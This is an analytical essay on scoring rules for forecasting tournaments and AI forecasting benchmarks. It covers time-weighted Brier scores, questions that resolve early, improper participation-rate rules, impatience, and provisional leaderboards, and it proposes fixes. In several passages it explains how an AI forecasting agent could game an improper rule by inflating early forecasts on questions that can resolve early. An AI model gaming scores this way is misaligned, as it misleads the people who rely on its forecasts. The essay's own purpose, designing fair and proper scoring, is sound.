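Coverage multipliers can also reward dishonesty. Sempere and Lawsen prove that the rule used by Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell, which includes a participation rate, is not proper. Under it, a forecaster can sometimes gain by reporting a probability much higher than they believe. A multiplier avoids this problem only if it is the same whatever happens, which is hard to guarantee if a question can resolve early.

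Metaculus has also considered using coverage to weight each question in a forecaster's average. Suppose someone has averaged +20 on 40 questions, then joins another halfway through and scores +20 while their forecast stands. Their time-averaged score on the new question is +10, which lowers a plain average to 19.8 but leaves the weighted average at 20. Weighting is fairer to someone who discovers a question late, but it again rewards selective timing, because an agent could raise its average by forecasting only on days when it had an unusually large lead over the others.

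### The time-weighted Brier score

The methods so far count every day equally. Schuler and colleagues argue that later days should count more, because forecasting gets easier as information accumulates and a late mistake is therefore a worse sign. Their time-weighted Brier score is

[sum of wₜ × (pₜ − X)²] / [sum of wₜ]

with 0.25 filled in for blank days. They prove that it is strictly proper for any positive weights, provided the organiser fixes them in advance. They propose four sets of weights, each suited to a different pattern of incoming information:

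- Linear weights, wₜ = t, suit information that arrives steadily, as with a share price at the end of the day.
- Square-root weights, wₜ = √t, suit cases where the early information is the most revealing, such as an election count.
- Logistic weights, wₜ = 1/(1 + e^(−(t − T/2))), rise sharply halfway through. The authors' example is a business decision such as whether Elon Musk would acquire Twitter.
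- Exponential weights, wₜ = eᵗ, suit questions that stay open until the very end, like a football match that is 0–0 until the last minute.

The next table applies these weights to the ten-day question. Its last column shows how much better the expected score would be for a forecaster who learned the Day 6 news on Day 1 than for the ordinary daily forecaster.

| Weights | Daily forecaster | Day 10 only | Gain from knowing the news five days early |
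|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.190 | 0.226 | 0.045 |
| Square-root | 0.172 | 0.216 | 0.034 |
| Linear | 0.157 | 0.206 | 0.025 |
| Logistic | 0.148 | 0.207 | 0.016 |
| Exponential | 0.066 | 0.098 | 0.001 |

Moderate late weights penalize this latecomer more than equal weights do. Linear weights increase the penalty for waiting from 0.036 to 0.049 because they put more weight on Days 6 to 9, when there was something to report and the latecomer had submitted nothing. But they also nearly halve the reward for anticipating the news.

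Steep weights help latecomers, especially on long questions. In a 100-day version of the example, the news arrives on Day 51 and the answer becomes almost certain on Day 91.

| Weights | Share of weight on first 50 days | Share on last 10 days | Cost of waiting until Day 91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 10% | 0.036 |
| Square-root | 36% | 15% | 0.045 |
| Linear | 25% | 19% | 0.050 |
| Logistic | 2% | 20% | 0.070 |
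| Exponential | almost 0% | 99.995% | 0.000004 |

With exponential weights, each day counts about 2.7 times as much as the day before, so the last day alone has 63% of the total weight. An agent can ignore the question for the first 90 days and lose only 0.000004. Logistic weights penalize that agent severely, but an agent that ignores only the first 50 days still loses almost nothing.

### The simulation

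Schuler and colleagues tested the scores in simulated tournaments, where they could set each forecaster's true skill and check which score recovered it best. Each tournament had 200 forecasters and 10 yes-or-no questions that stayed open for 90 days. More skilled forecasters were more accurate, and accuracy improved over time. The researchers combined four patterns of incoming information with high or low levels of strategic delay and high or low levels of delay for other reasons, such as lack of time. They ran each of the 16 resulting conditions 1,000 times. Strategic delayers made their first forecast in the second half of the 90 days, and they were about half of the forecasters in the conditions with high strategic delay.

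In all 16 conditions, every score that penalised blank days tracked true skill better, on average, than the ordinary score, which ignores them. These scores differed little from each other on average, but linear, square-root and logistic weights gave more consistent results than exponential weights, the 50% fill-in with equal weights, or the group fill-in. Matching the weights to the actual pattern of information made little difference, so an organiser doesn't need to guess that pattern correctly.

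The result depends on the main simulation's assumption that skilled forecasters tended to start earlier, which made a blank day evidence of low skill. When the researchers removed the correlations between skill and the forecasters' other traits, the three better sets of weights lost their advantage, even over the score that ignores blank days. They suggest that delay had become noise, unrelated to skill.

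This matters for AI agents because an agent's starting date may reflect only its operator's budget or a scheduling setting. If the most sophisticated operators are also the ones who work out that waiting improves scores, more skilled agents could even start later. The simulation also can't show how agents would respond to a new rule, because it applied every score to the same forecasts. The case for charging agents for missing days therefore rests more on the incentive calculations above than on the simulation.

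### The tournament data

The same paper then applied the scores to four years of the Good Judgment Project, with 9,694 forecasters, 414,168 scores and 498 questions that were open for 112 days on average. The researchers regressed each score on the others. A coefficient of 1 would mean that two scores rose and fell one for one.

The score that ignores blank days had correlation coefficients of 0.63 to 0.69 with the other scores. Among the scores that account for timing, the coefficients ranged from 0.94 to 1.00. The score that fills blank days with 50% and weights all days equally was statistically indistinguishable from the linear and square-root versions, with coefficients of 0.99 and 1.00. Penalizing missing days therefore changed the assessment of forecasters considerably, and adding late weights made very little further difference.

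Schuler and colleagues still recommend linear weights as the default because they separated superforecasters from everyone else most clearly. The coefficient for belonging to a superforecaster team was −0.85 on the linear score, where lower is better. The association was 0.07 weaker with the 50% fill-in and equal weights, and 0.29 weaker when the score ignored blank days.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the project chose its superforecasters for their earlier results and put them in teams together, so they were likely to be unusually diligent as well as accurate. A score that gives late updates heavy weight would favor diligent forecasters even if it measured foresight no better. Most of the 0.29 improvement also comes from penalizing missing days, since changing from equal to linear weights adds only 0.07.

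The choice of score also affected a well-known earlier finding that short probability training and teamwork make forecasters more accurate. Both showed a small benefit under the score that ignores blank days, but neither did under the scores that account for timing. The paper suggests that training and team meetings take time and so delay people's forecasts. If so, the training may well have improved people's forecasts while also making them later.

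### Should late or early accuracy count more?

The main argument for weighting later days more heavily is that an early correct forecast may be luck. Schuler and colleagues rank a forecaster who is wrong early and right late above one who is right early and wrong late, because a forecaster who understood the situation would not have abandoned a correct forecast as the evidence for it was improving.

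An error of a given size is much easier to distinguish from bad luck near the end of a question, when the true probability is often close to 0% or 100%. Suppose one forecaster reports the true probability q and a rival's forecast is off by 0.1. The rival's Brier score is worse by 0.01 on average, but the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.2 × √(q(1 − q)), which is 0.1 when q is 50% and about 0.02 when q is 99%.

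The argument for giving early days more weight is that people need forecasts before they act. A company that must decide by Day 5 gains nothing from an excellent forecast on Day 10. *Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts in Prediction Tournaments* supports this view, starting from the Good Judgment Project's motto, "See the Future Sooner". It defines a good forecast as an accurate one made earlier than other good forecasts. By this standard, predicting an industry's annual sales to within 1% a year ahead is better than doing so five days before publication.

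Schuler and colleagues acknowledge the objection in a footnote. They reply that early accuracy helps managers consistently only if it comes from real foresight, since lucky early forecasts will eventually be followed by unlucky ones. This is true, but it better supports scoring people on many questions than discounting their early forecasts. Luck averages out over hundreds of questions, and AI agents can easily answer that many. Schuler and colleagues also point out that managers often reverse good decisions because of later, less accurate forecasts, which is a fair reason to keep some weight on late days.

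For AI forecasters there is another reason to value early accuracy. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which describes the Prophet Arena benchmark, compared language models with prediction markets at different times before resolution. Some models beat the market further from resolution, but the market absorbed breaking news faster and was the most accurate shortly before resolution. Giving late days more weight would concentrate the score on the period when readers can already get a better forecast from the market. It would also favour agents that check the news or the market price most often, which takes little judgement.

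### Contests that weight early forecasts more

Infinite Games used early weights for AI agents on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants for computing work. It divided the life of a question into n intervals, numbered from k = 0, and gave each the weight

wₖ = exp(1 − n/(n − k))

With ten intervals, the weights are 1, 0.89, 0.78, 0.65, 0.51, 0.37, 0.22, 0.10, 0.02 and 0.0001. The formula therefore gives earlier predictions more weight, although the project's description says that later ones count more. Infinite Games' *Becoming a Miner*, a guide for participants, also says that earlier forecasts are better, and it gives the interval length as four hours. For most events, the contest also stopped accepting predictions 24 hours before resolution, which excluded many late near-certain submissions.

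On the ten-day question, with blank days scored at 0.25, these weights give the daily forecaster 0.236 and the latecomer 0.250. The latecomer's excellent forecast on Day 10 barely affects its score. But it scores only 0.014 worse than the daily forecaster, because most of the weight falls on the first five days, when nobody knew anything. Weighting early days heavily mainly rewards agents that find something out before the others do. The forecaster who learned the Day 6 news on Day 1 would gain 0.076, compared with 0.045 under equal weights and 0.025 under linear ones.

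Early weights have the opposite weakness to exponential ones, because they give agents little reason to keep updating. The last three of the ten intervals have about 2.5% of the weight, so an agent could abandon the question after Day 7 with little effect on its score. That is a problem for a platform whose readers want a current probability throughout.

CrunchDAO now runs its contest with Numinous on the same part of the Bittensor network. The system itself calls each registered model for a prediction, and only models registered before an event is broadcast can forecast it, so agents have much less control over timing.

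Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026*, which allows bots, goes further and puts all the weight on one early moment. The forecasts standing on the night of January 17 determine the rankings and the split of a $10,000 prize pool, although many questions run through the year. Entrants can keep updating their forecasts, but later updates count only toward the site's ordinary leaderboards. Metaculus has suggested something similar for its own rankings, scoring each forecast when a question is 10% of the way through its life. It hoped this would reward good judgement without requiring people to follow the news constantly.

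A platform that knows when its readers will act should put most of the weight before that date. Without such a date, equal weights with a charge of 0.25 for blank days are a sensible default. They penalize waiting and reward early knowledge more than any of the four late weightings do, and in the Good Judgment data they produced almost the same assessments of forecasters as linear weights.

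## Questions that can resolve before their deadline

Equal weights are easy to apply when a question stays open for its full scheduled life, but many questions resolve early. Metaculus gives the example "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?" This question can resolve Yes on any day before 2030, but No only when 2030 arrives. If someone lands in 2027, the platform has to decide how to treat the remaining years. Ignoring them and averaging the score over the days up to the landing makes the score improper, so forecasters can gain by reporting probabilities they don't believe.

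### Averaging up to resolution

Suppose forecasters are predicting whether an event will happen within 100 days. If it happens on Day 10, the platform averages over ten days, so each day has a weight of 1/10. If it never happens, the platform averages over all 100 days, so each day has a weight of 1/100. A forecast made on Day 1 therefore counts ten times as much if the event happens on Day 10 as it does if the event never happens.

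A forecaster can exploit this by starting high and lowering its forecast later. A high early forecast gets a lot of credit if the event happens soon. If it doesn't, the forecaster can dilute the mistake with low forecasts over the rest of the 100 days.

### How outcome-dependent weights change the best forecast

Let p be the forecaster's true probability and r the probability they report. The platform multiplies the Brier score by w₁ if the event happens and by w₀ if it does not. The expected penalty is

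p × w₁ × (1 − r)² + (1 − p) × w₀ × r²

Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives

p × w₁ × (1 − r) = (1 − p) × w₀ × r

and so the best report is

r = p × w₁ / (p × w₁ + (1 − p) × w₀)

Unless the forecaster is certain, this equals p only when the two weights are the same. The result is easier to use in terms of odds:

r / (1 − r) = (w₁ / w₀) × p / (1 − p)

A forecaster gets the best expected score by multiplying their honest odds by the ratio of the weights. In the 100-day example, suppose the event can happen only on Day 10. A forecaster who thinks it has a 10% chance of happening has honest odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by ten gives 10 to 9, so their best report is 53%.

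Switching to another proper rule doesn't help. Under any rule, the weighted forecaster's expected score equals a constant times the expected score of a person who believes r and makes the same report. A proper rule gives that person the best expected score for reporting r, so the original forecaster also does best by reporting r.

Subtracting the crowd's score doesn't help either, because a forecaster can't change that score, so the subtraction doesn't change which report is best for them. Cultivate Labs, which builds the software for Good Judgment Open, typically uses relative Brier scores of this kind, according to a comment by one of its developers on a forum post co-written by Sempere.

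When the event could happen on many different days, w₁ is the average weight over all the ways the answer could be Yes, and w₀ is the average over all the ways it could be No. If these averages are equal, early resolution causes no distortion. If No is the answer that can come early, the distortion is reversed. For example, the Good Judgment Project asked whether Bashar al-Assad would remain President of Syria through January 31, 2012. The question could resolve No whenever he left, but it could resolve Yes only at the deadline. Averaging scores up to resolution would push forecasts on this question down, and would push them up if the question asked whether he would leave.

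The same formula rules out the convenient method of scoring whichever AI forecast was standing a week before each question resolved. On the Moon question, a forecast standing in 2027 would count only if a landing followed a week later, so w₀ is zero. A forecaster would therefore do best by reporting 100% on every day except the one a week before the deadline. A benchmark can safely score the forecast standing on a date fixed in advance, or a fixed number of days before the scheduled close.

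### Turning a 10% belief into 74%

Sempere and Lawsen use a question with a 10% chance of resolving Yes after two weeks. Otherwise, it resolves No after a year. Once the two weeks have passed, everyone knows the answer and can forecast 0%, so only the opening forecast matters. It has all the weight if the answer is Yes and 2/52 of the weight if it is No:

r = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52) = 0.743

A forecaster who believes the probability is 10% gets the best expected score by reporting 74%. This lowers their expected Brier score from 0.081 to 0.026, a much larger improvement than most forecasters could get from better research.

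In their most extreme example, the forecaster believes 1%, and the event can happen only on the first day of a two-year question. The paper prints the best report as 99.86%, but the calculation puts 1 where the formula needs 0.01. The correct figure is about 88%:

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99/730) = 0.881

Their broader point that the distortion has practically no limit still holds. As the early period becomes a smaller share of the question's duration, the best report for any belief above zero gets closer to 100%.

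Most real events have no fixed date. Suppose a question lasts 180 days, and a forecaster sees a 10% chance that the event will happen, spread evenly over those days. The honest probability falls with each day that the event doesn't happen. The next table compares it with the best report when the platform averages scores up to resolution.

| Day | Honest forecast | Best report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 39% |
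| 31 | 8.5% | 16.5% |
| 91 | 5.3% | 7.1% |
| 151 | 1.8% | 2.0% |

The distortion is largest at the start, when readers still have time to act and most need a reliable probability, and it almost disappears by the end. Sempere and Lawsen imagine a question, asked at the start of the Cuban missile crisis, about whether there would be a nuclear exchange within two years. An exchange would probably have come early, so the rule would have encouraged forecasters to exaggerate the danger when governments most needed an accurate estimate.

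An AI agent could exploit the flaw by reading each question's resolution criteria, estimating when it could resolve, and applying the formula. The agent wouldn't need to know more about the event than an honest agent does.

### Good Judgment Open and the Thai prime minister

Sempere and Lawsen argue that the participation-rate rule is improper because it measured a forecaster's coverage only up to the day a question resolved. Good Judgment Open, CSET-Foretell and other platforms on Cultivate Labs' software used this rule, which multiplied a forecaster's average Brier score by their coverage. Anyone who forecast throughout the first ten days of a 100-day question would get 100% coverage if it resolved on Day 10.

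Their example is a Good Judgment Open question on whether Prayut Chan-o-cha would cease to be prime minister of Thailand before April 23, 2021. They argue that the crowd's early forecasts were much too high, as the scoring rule would encourage. For comparison, they plot an estimate based only on his 2,346 days in power, which gives roughly a 7% chance of his leaving in the 182 days the question covered. Another of their curves starts at 66% and falls as time runs out. If the chance of his leaving was spread evenly over the period, someone who believed that chance was about 25% would do best to report 66% at the start.

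This is weak evidence that the rule influenced anyone. Prayut was facing mass protests when the question opened in October 2020, so many forecasters may have honestly thought he would lose office. A better test would compare early forecasts with outcomes on many questions that could resolve early, and on similar ones that could not.

Sempere and Lawsen don't think the forecasters did it deliberately. They suggest that people who happen to forecast high at the start get better scores and rise in the rankings, or that forecasters learn the habit by treating their scores as feedback. Either process could work faster on AI systems. A developer who keeps whichever version of an agent scores best, or trains a model directly on the score, could produce an agent that exaggerates early forecasts without anyone intending it.

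### A vote against fixing it

Good Judgment Inc, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, told Sempere and Lawsen that it had already raised the flaw with IARPA, the US intelligence research agency, during the agency's Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) tournament. The other participants voted not to correct it. The company also said that its professional superforecasters work on an internal platform with a proper scoring rule.

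Good Judgment Inc pointed to "Proper scoring of contingent stopping questions", a paper by Karvetski, Minto and Twardy. Sempere and Lawsen listed it as unpublished in 2021, and it still appears to be unpublished.

The flaw could also have affected research based on the tournament. One of the Good Judgment Project's best-known techniques was extremizing, or moving the crowd's forecast closer to 0% or 100%, such as from 70% to 85%. Sempere and Lawsen show that the flawed rule can reward this even when the original forecast was correct. In their example, an event has a 25% chance of happening on each of four days, provided it hasn't happened already. The honest forecasts on the four days are 68%, 58%, 44% and 25%, but a forecaster gets the best expected score under the rule by reporting 84%, 68%, 48% and 25%.

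The extremized forecasts of 75%, 65%, 35% and 20% also score better than the honest ones. All of the gain comes from raising the first two forecasts, and lowering the last two makes the score worse. So on questions where only Yes can come early, the flaw can explain a benefit from extremizing upwards but not from extremizing downwards.

Sempere and Lawsen doubt that the flaw decided the tournament. They estimate that exploiting it could have given an advantage of 10% to 20%, while Good Judgment reported that its superforecasters were 35% to 72% more accurate than any other research team. They also guess that the flaw had little effect on the extremizing results. That seems reasonable, although both estimates rest on made-up examples. Rescoring the original forecasts with a proper rule would be better.

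Good Judgment Open may still use the flawed rule. In 2020, Schuler and colleagues gave a formula for its score that divides by the number of days on which a question could be forecast. The formula has the flaw if that number stops growing when the question resolves, which it does according to Sempere and Lawsen's 2021 account. It is unclear whether Good Judgment Open has changed its rule since then. CSET-Foretell later became INFER and then the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which, according to RAND, has ended and survives only as an archive.

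### Fixing the weights in advance

The repair is to divide by the number of days the question was scheduled to last. If T is that number, the score becomes

(1/T) × [sum of (pₜ − X)² over the days until resolution]

The days after resolution stay in the average with a score of zero. Each forecast made while the question is open therefore has a weight of 1/T whichever way the question ends. This makes w₁ equal to w₀, so the best report is the honest one. In the two-week example, the expected score is now 0.003 for an honest 10% and 0.019 for 74%.

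Metaculus' *New scoring system* (2016) said a change to the site's scoring fixed "a concern with how early resolutions are treated". The site now calls its method "score truncation", but Sempere and Lawsen use "truncate" for the opposite practice, in which the platform cuts off the days after resolution.

Metaculus illustrates the method with Alex, who has a performance review this week and is forecasting whether they will lose their job this year. Alex sees a 20% chance of failing the review and losing the job immediately, and otherwise a 5% chance of losing it at the end of the year. Alex's honest forecast is therefore 24% this week and 5% for the other 51 weeks. The next table shows the expected Baseline score for that strategy and for two exaggerated opening forecasts, each followed by an honest 5%.

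| Opening forecast | Averaged up to resolution | Fixed weights, zero after resolution |
|---|---|---|
| 24% (honest) | +36 | +56 |
| 93% | +70 | +52 |
| 99% | +68 | +48 |

Metaculus uses a forecast of 99% in its example of a dishonest strategy. The formula above shows that 93% would do slightly better, but both do worse than forecasting honestly when the weights are fixed.

### What to enter after resolution

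The score a platform enters for the days after a question resolves affects which questions are worth answering, but not what to forecast on them, because forecasters get that score whatever they forecast. Zero is a neutral score on the Baseline scale, but it is a perfect Brier score. Suppose a question is scheduled to close in 100 days but will resolve tomorrow, with Yes and No equally likely. An agent that knows nothing and forecasts 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 for one day and zero for the other 99, which averages to 0.0025. If a platform ranks agents by average Brier score and lets them choose their questions, agents have an incentive to choose questions that will probably resolve soon.

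Entering 0.25 for those days creates the opposite problem. The same question then scores 0.25 almost regardless of how well anyone forecasts it, so an agent with a good average should avoid it. Either number is fine if every agent must answer the same questions, because it adds the same amount to every agent's score.

Another option is to pool the questions by adding up the penalties from every day on which each question was open and dividing by the total number of those days. Early resolution still changes the number of days, but only slightly when there are many questions. Suppose an agent forecasts 100 one-year questions, and all run their full length except Sempere and Lawsen's two-week case. A Yes after two weeks reduces the total time from 5,200 weeks to 5,150, so w₁/w₀ is about 1.01 and the best report for a 10% belief is 10.1%. With only two questions, the best report would be about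 18%. Pooling is therefore a reasonable approximation for a large benchmark but not for a small contest. It avoids the artificial scores but still favors easy questions.

### Small rewards for being right

The main drawback of fixing the weights is that correct forecasts can get very low scores. If Alex forecasts 99% and loses the job this week, averaging up to resolution gives a Baseline score of +99. Fixed weights give +2, because the forecast stood for only one of the 52 weeks. Sempere and Lawsen report that new Metaculus users expressed surprise at this so often that the site added an explanation to its FAQ. The explanation now appears under the heading "Why did I get a small score when I was right?"

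Besides disappointing users, this gives forecasters little reason to research events that may happen soon, even though honest forecasts still maximize their expected score. Suppose Alex forgets about the review and forecasts 5% from the start. That forecast is badly wrong in the first week, when accuracy matters most, but the mistake lowers Alex's expected score by only 0.6 points. An agent that focuses its research on the questions where it can gain the most points would probably ignore the review too.

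An organizer who knows when the important period is can give it more weight in advance. If the first week had half the total weight, a forecaster who ignored the review would lose about 15 points, and Alex's best opening forecast would still be 24%. The organizer could also ask a separate question about whether Alex will lose the job this week. Both methods require the organizer to identify the important date before forecasting begins. Increasing the weight after seeing what happened would bring back the original flaw.

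### Late weights make the flaw worse

Schuler and colleagues propose a time-weighted Brier score that divides by the total weight of all the days on which the question could be forecast. If that total includes only the days up to resolution, the score is improper for the same reason as an ordinary average, and the distortion is larger.

Giving later days more weight makes an early forecast count for very little if the question runs its full length. But if the question resolves early, the early days are the only ones scored, so they get all the weight. The next table applies this to a question with a 10% chance of resolving Yes after 14 days, and which otherwise resolves No after 364 days.

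| Weights | Ratio w₁/w₀ | Best report for a 10% belief |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 26 | 74% |
| Square-root | 127 | 93% |
| Linear | 633 | 98.6% |
| Exponential | about e³⁵⁰ | almost exactly 100% |

Under linear weights, which Schuler and colleagues recommend as the default, reporting 98.6% would improve the expected score from 0.081 to about 0.001. Logistic weights add a complication because their formula uses the question's length to set when the weights rise. If the platform enters the actual length, early resolution changes each day's weight as well as the total. This would affect Schuler and colleagues' Twitter example, which they describe as a decision announced before the question's scheduled end.

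As before, the platform should calculate every weight and their total from the scheduled number of days, and keep both unchanged if the question ends early. Schuler and colleagues recommend choosing weights beforehand because a scoring rule has to give forecasters the right incentives as well as grade them afterwards, and the same reason applies here.

With linear weights, however, the repair leaves even less reward for early forecasts. Equal weights give the first 14 days 3.8% of the total, while linear weights give them only 0.16%. An agent could forecast carelessly for those two weeks with almost no effect on its score, even if the event was most likely to happen then. This adds to the case for equal weights as the default.

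## Rewards and rankings issued before every question has resolved

Fixing the weights in advance makes a score proper, but a platform must also decide when to pay rewards or publish rankings. If forecasters can earn points for a Yes in March but for a No only in December, impatient forecasters have a reason to overstate the chance of Yes. A leaderboard that counts only the questions resolved so far gives even perfectly patient forecasters a much stronger reason to do so.

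### Why impatient forecasters overstate early events

In *Time preference effects in forecasting*, Hoga and Lehmann (2026) use a best-of-three series to explain the problem. Alice has beaten Bob in the first match, and a forecaster gives a probability that she will win the series. The organizer pays the forecaster according to the Brier score as soon as the series ends.

Suppose the players are evenly matched. Alice has a 50% chance of winning the series in the second match and a 25% chance of winning it in the third, so the honest forecast is 75%. Bob can win the series only in the third match. If the forecaster values money after the second match 10% more than the same amount after the third, the expected penalty for reporting G is

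0.5 × 1.1 × (1 − G)² + 0.25 × (1 − G)² + 0.25 × G²

This is lowest when G = 0.80/1.05, or about 76%. The forecaster's impatience gives extra weight to one outcome, just as averaging up to resolution does. If the question had asked whether Bob would win, the best report would be about 24% instead of 25%.

The incentive grows with the length of the question. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening before the deadline, spread evenly over the period, and the forecaster discounts later rewards by 10% a year. The best report is 31% on a one-year question and 42% on a ten-year question.

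Hoga and Lehmann prove a similar result for forecasts of dates, using an extension of the Brier score. An impatient forecaster does best by moving probability from later dates to earlier ones, which also raises the reported chance that the event will happen before the deadline. If an event is equally likely at any time in the next ten years, the forecaster with the 10% discount rate does best by putting about 62% on the first five years, and an extremely impatient one by putting everything on the earliest possible date.

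An operator who shuts down agents that earn little in their first few months gives early outcomes extra weight, even if the agents themselves are not impatient.

### The evidence from Metaculus

Metaculus awards points soon after a question resolves, so researchers can look for the effect in its records. Hoga and Lehmann classified 2,005 binary questions from the site by hand. Of these, 775 had a fixed date, such as whether Republicans would control the US Senate after the 2022 election. Another 798 could resolve Yes at any time but No only at the deadline, such as whether Joe Biden would announce before July 15, 2024 that he would not accept his party's nomination. The remaining questions could resolve No early or were ambiguous.

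The main comparison used 215,581 forecasts by 202 people who had each forecast many fixed-date and many any-time questions. When they forecast 25%, the event happened 23.2% of the time on fixed-date questions and 17.1% of the time on any-time questions.

Part of this gap could come from differences in subject, since elections have fixed dates and wars do not, or from different forecasters choosing each kind of question. To account for subject, Hoga and Lehmann weighted the forecasts to balance 80 topic labels. To account for differences between forecasters, they compared each person's forecasts on one kind of question with their forecasts on the other. Neither adjustment changed the result much.

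In the adjusted regression, when forecasts were 10 points higher, events happened 10.7 points more often on fixed-date questions but only 9.4 points more often on any-time questions. The difference in slope is about ten times its standard error. According to the fitted lines, events that happen 30% of the time get an average forecast of 32.9% if they have a fixed date and 36.4% if they can happen at any time. For events that happen 70% of the time, the average forecasts are 70% and 79%. The straight line fits badly at high probabilities, where it implies a forecast of just over 100% for any-time events that happen 90% of the time.

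Miscalibration added about 0.011 to the average Brier score on any-time questions, compared with 0.0023 on fixed-date ones.

### Does impatience explain the gap?

The gap looks too large for ordinary impatience to explain. Suppose a question runs for one year and the event is equally likely to happen at any point in it. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% and discounts future rewards by 10% a year should report 71%. Reporting 79% would take a discount rate of about 140% a year. Half of the Metaculus forecasts looked no more than 118 days ahead, so discounting should have affected them even less. Perhaps people value quick recognition that much, but some other cause probably contributes.

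Hoga and Lehmann suspect that their study underestimates what people would do if they cared only about discounted scores, because most people like to be honest and some don't understand the scoring. The arithmetic suggests that the study overestimates it, unless people who care only about discounted scores are extraordinarily impatient.

They also repeated the analysis using only each person's first forecast on a question, then only the last. They expected a larger effect for first forecasts because people make them longer before the outcome. The difference in slope was −0.124 for first forecasts and −0.115 for last ones, and these values are too close to show much of a pattern.

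A simpler explanation is that people overestimate change. Any-time questions are usually about whether something will change before a deadline, such as whether a president will dissolve parliament. Someone who expects too much change would forecast too high on these questions, however patient they were.

Hoga and Lehmann acknowledge that their main comparison can't separate a bias of this kind from impatience. To argue for impatience, they use 197 questions that could resolve early only as No. Forecasts on these questions tended to be too low, as their theory predicts. This is evidence against a general habit of giving high numbers. It isn't evidence against overestimating change, because forecasters who overestimate the chance that a leader will fall also underestimate the chance that the leader will stay. Overestimating change is a less natural explanation for most of the 197 questions,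 which were about competitions. But the pattern was less clear on these questions, and they considered the sample too small and too narrow in subject for their full analysis.

The study gives good evidence that these forecasters' probabilities on any-time questions were too high, but weaker evidence about why. An experiment could settle the cause by giving people the same questions and randomly choosing whether they receive their scores at resolution or at the deadline.

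### Four possible remedies

Hoga and Lehmann consider several remedies. A platform could increase later rewards to offset discounting, but it would have to know each forecaster's discount rate. It could correct forecasts afterwards, but only if it knew exactly how forecasters had distorted them. Offering no reward would remove the incentive to exaggerate but also the incentive to be accurate, and forecasters would still care about their reputations.

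They prefer the fourth remedy, paying on a fixed date. For example, a platform could ask whether China will have invaded Taiwan by January 1 and pay nobody until then, even if an invasion happens the previous March. Yes and No forecasts then pay out on the same day, so impatience affects both equally. The main drawback is that a distant payment date gives forecasters little motivation, while an early one leaves out the long-term risks that many readers care about. Delaying payment also can't delay the effect on forecasters' reputations, since everyone can see who was right as soon as the event happens.

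This remedy suits AI contests well because organizers can hold prize money in reserve, and an operator running thousands of forecasts receives steady payments once the first dates have passed.

### Leaderboards based on questions resolved so far

Suppose a benchmark opens 1,000 questions on January 1, each with a 20% chance of resolving Yes. Yes resolutions are spread evenly over the year, but a question can resolve No only on December 31. After three months, about 50 questions have resolved, all of them Yes. The next table compares two forecasters who answered every question on the first day, an honest one who said 20% and another who said 99%.

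| Time since opening | Questions resolved | Resolved Yes | Brier score, 20% forecaster | Brier score, 99% forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50 | 50 | 0.64 | 0.0001 |
| 6 months | 100 | 100 | 0.64 | 0.0001 |
| 9 months | 150 | 150 | 0.64 | 0.0001 |
| 12 months | 1,000 | 200 | 0.16 | 0.78 |

The forecaster who reports 99% leads with a nearly perfect score until the last day of the year, when No outcomes first count and the score falls sharply. Before then, only Yes outcomes count, so the best report for any honest belief above zero is 100%.

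Adding new questions regularly reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. Suppose the benchmark opens another 1,000 of these questions every three months. After two years, 5,300 have resolved, 1,300 of them Yes, so a forecaster who always says 24.5% beats one who always says the correct 20%.

The remedy is to count a question only after its scheduled date has passed. If a question scheduled for December resolves in March, it is counted in December, along with the questions from the same group that were still open. In the two-year example, this leaves 5,000 questions, of which 20% resolved Yes. Hoga and Lehmann took the same precaution in their study, removing 35 questions to avoid what they call a "surprisingly early bias".

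Provisional rankings can cause harm even if nobody receives a prize for them. Metaculus shows a tournament leaderboard once one question has resolved but divides the prize pool only at the end, which protects the prizes if every question has reached its scheduled date by then. But *Announcing Metaculus Summer 2026 FutureEval Bot Tournament* encourages newcomers to enter an early version of a bot and improve it during the season. A developer guided by the provisional scores could make the bot's forecasts worse.

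### Scoring forecasts up to a fixed horizon

Waiting for every scheduled date is slow, especially on questions that run for years. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) describes a way to score forecasts of when events will happen without waiting that long and without favoring events that have already happened. In one of its river-flood datasets, more than 81% of the seven-day forecast periods ended before the river reached even the minor flood level, so dropping the cases without a flood would discard most of the evidence.

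The problem appears in a simulation of 10,000 products that fail after six months on average. Two invented forecasters, Hannah and Penny, know the same part of each product's history. Hannah forecasts each failure date correctly from what she knows, while Penny predicts failures too early. After four months, about 21% of the products have failed. Scoring only those products gives Penny 0.237 and Hannah 0.315. Lower scores are better, so Penny ranks ahead of Hannah despite making worse forecasts.

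Their remedy scores every product, whether or not it has failed. Each forecaster gives a probability that the product will have failed by each date. For every date up to the horizon, the method takes the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the product has failed by then and 0 if it hasn't. It then adds these up. With a six-month horizon, Hannah wins with a score of 0.232 to Penny's 0.275, and she also wins with a twelve-month horizon.

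The method must cut off every forecast at the same point. An existing score cuts off forecasts only for products that are still working and uses the whole forecast for products that have failed. With a two-month horizon, that score again puts Penny ahead.

A benchmark can use this method by asking at the start for the probability that each event will happen by each of several dates. In the 1,000-question example, it would also ask whether each event will happen by March 31. The honest answer of 5% scores about 0.05 in April, while an answer of 99% scores about 0.93. The benchmark can pay for the March forecast in April without rewarding impatience, because it again pays on the same day whether the outcome is Yes or No. If an event happens in February, the benchmark must still wait to pay for the forecasts about later dates.

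The choice of horizon can change the ranking of imperfect forecasters. Omar knows as much as Hannah but predicts failures too late. He beats a less informed but well-calibrated forecaster over six months and loses to that forecaster over twelve. An organizer should therefore choose the horizon before seeing any results.

Taggart and colleagues prove that medians and other percentiles can be scored fairly in this way, but average dates can't. Suppose two forecasters both put 90% on an event happening in year 1. One puts the remaining 10% on year 11 and the other on year 51, so their average dates are 2 years and 6 years away. Nothing that happens in the first ten years can show which of them is right. A platform that scores AI timelines early should ask for the median date or for probabilities by given dates.

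### How AI benchmarks treat unresolved questions

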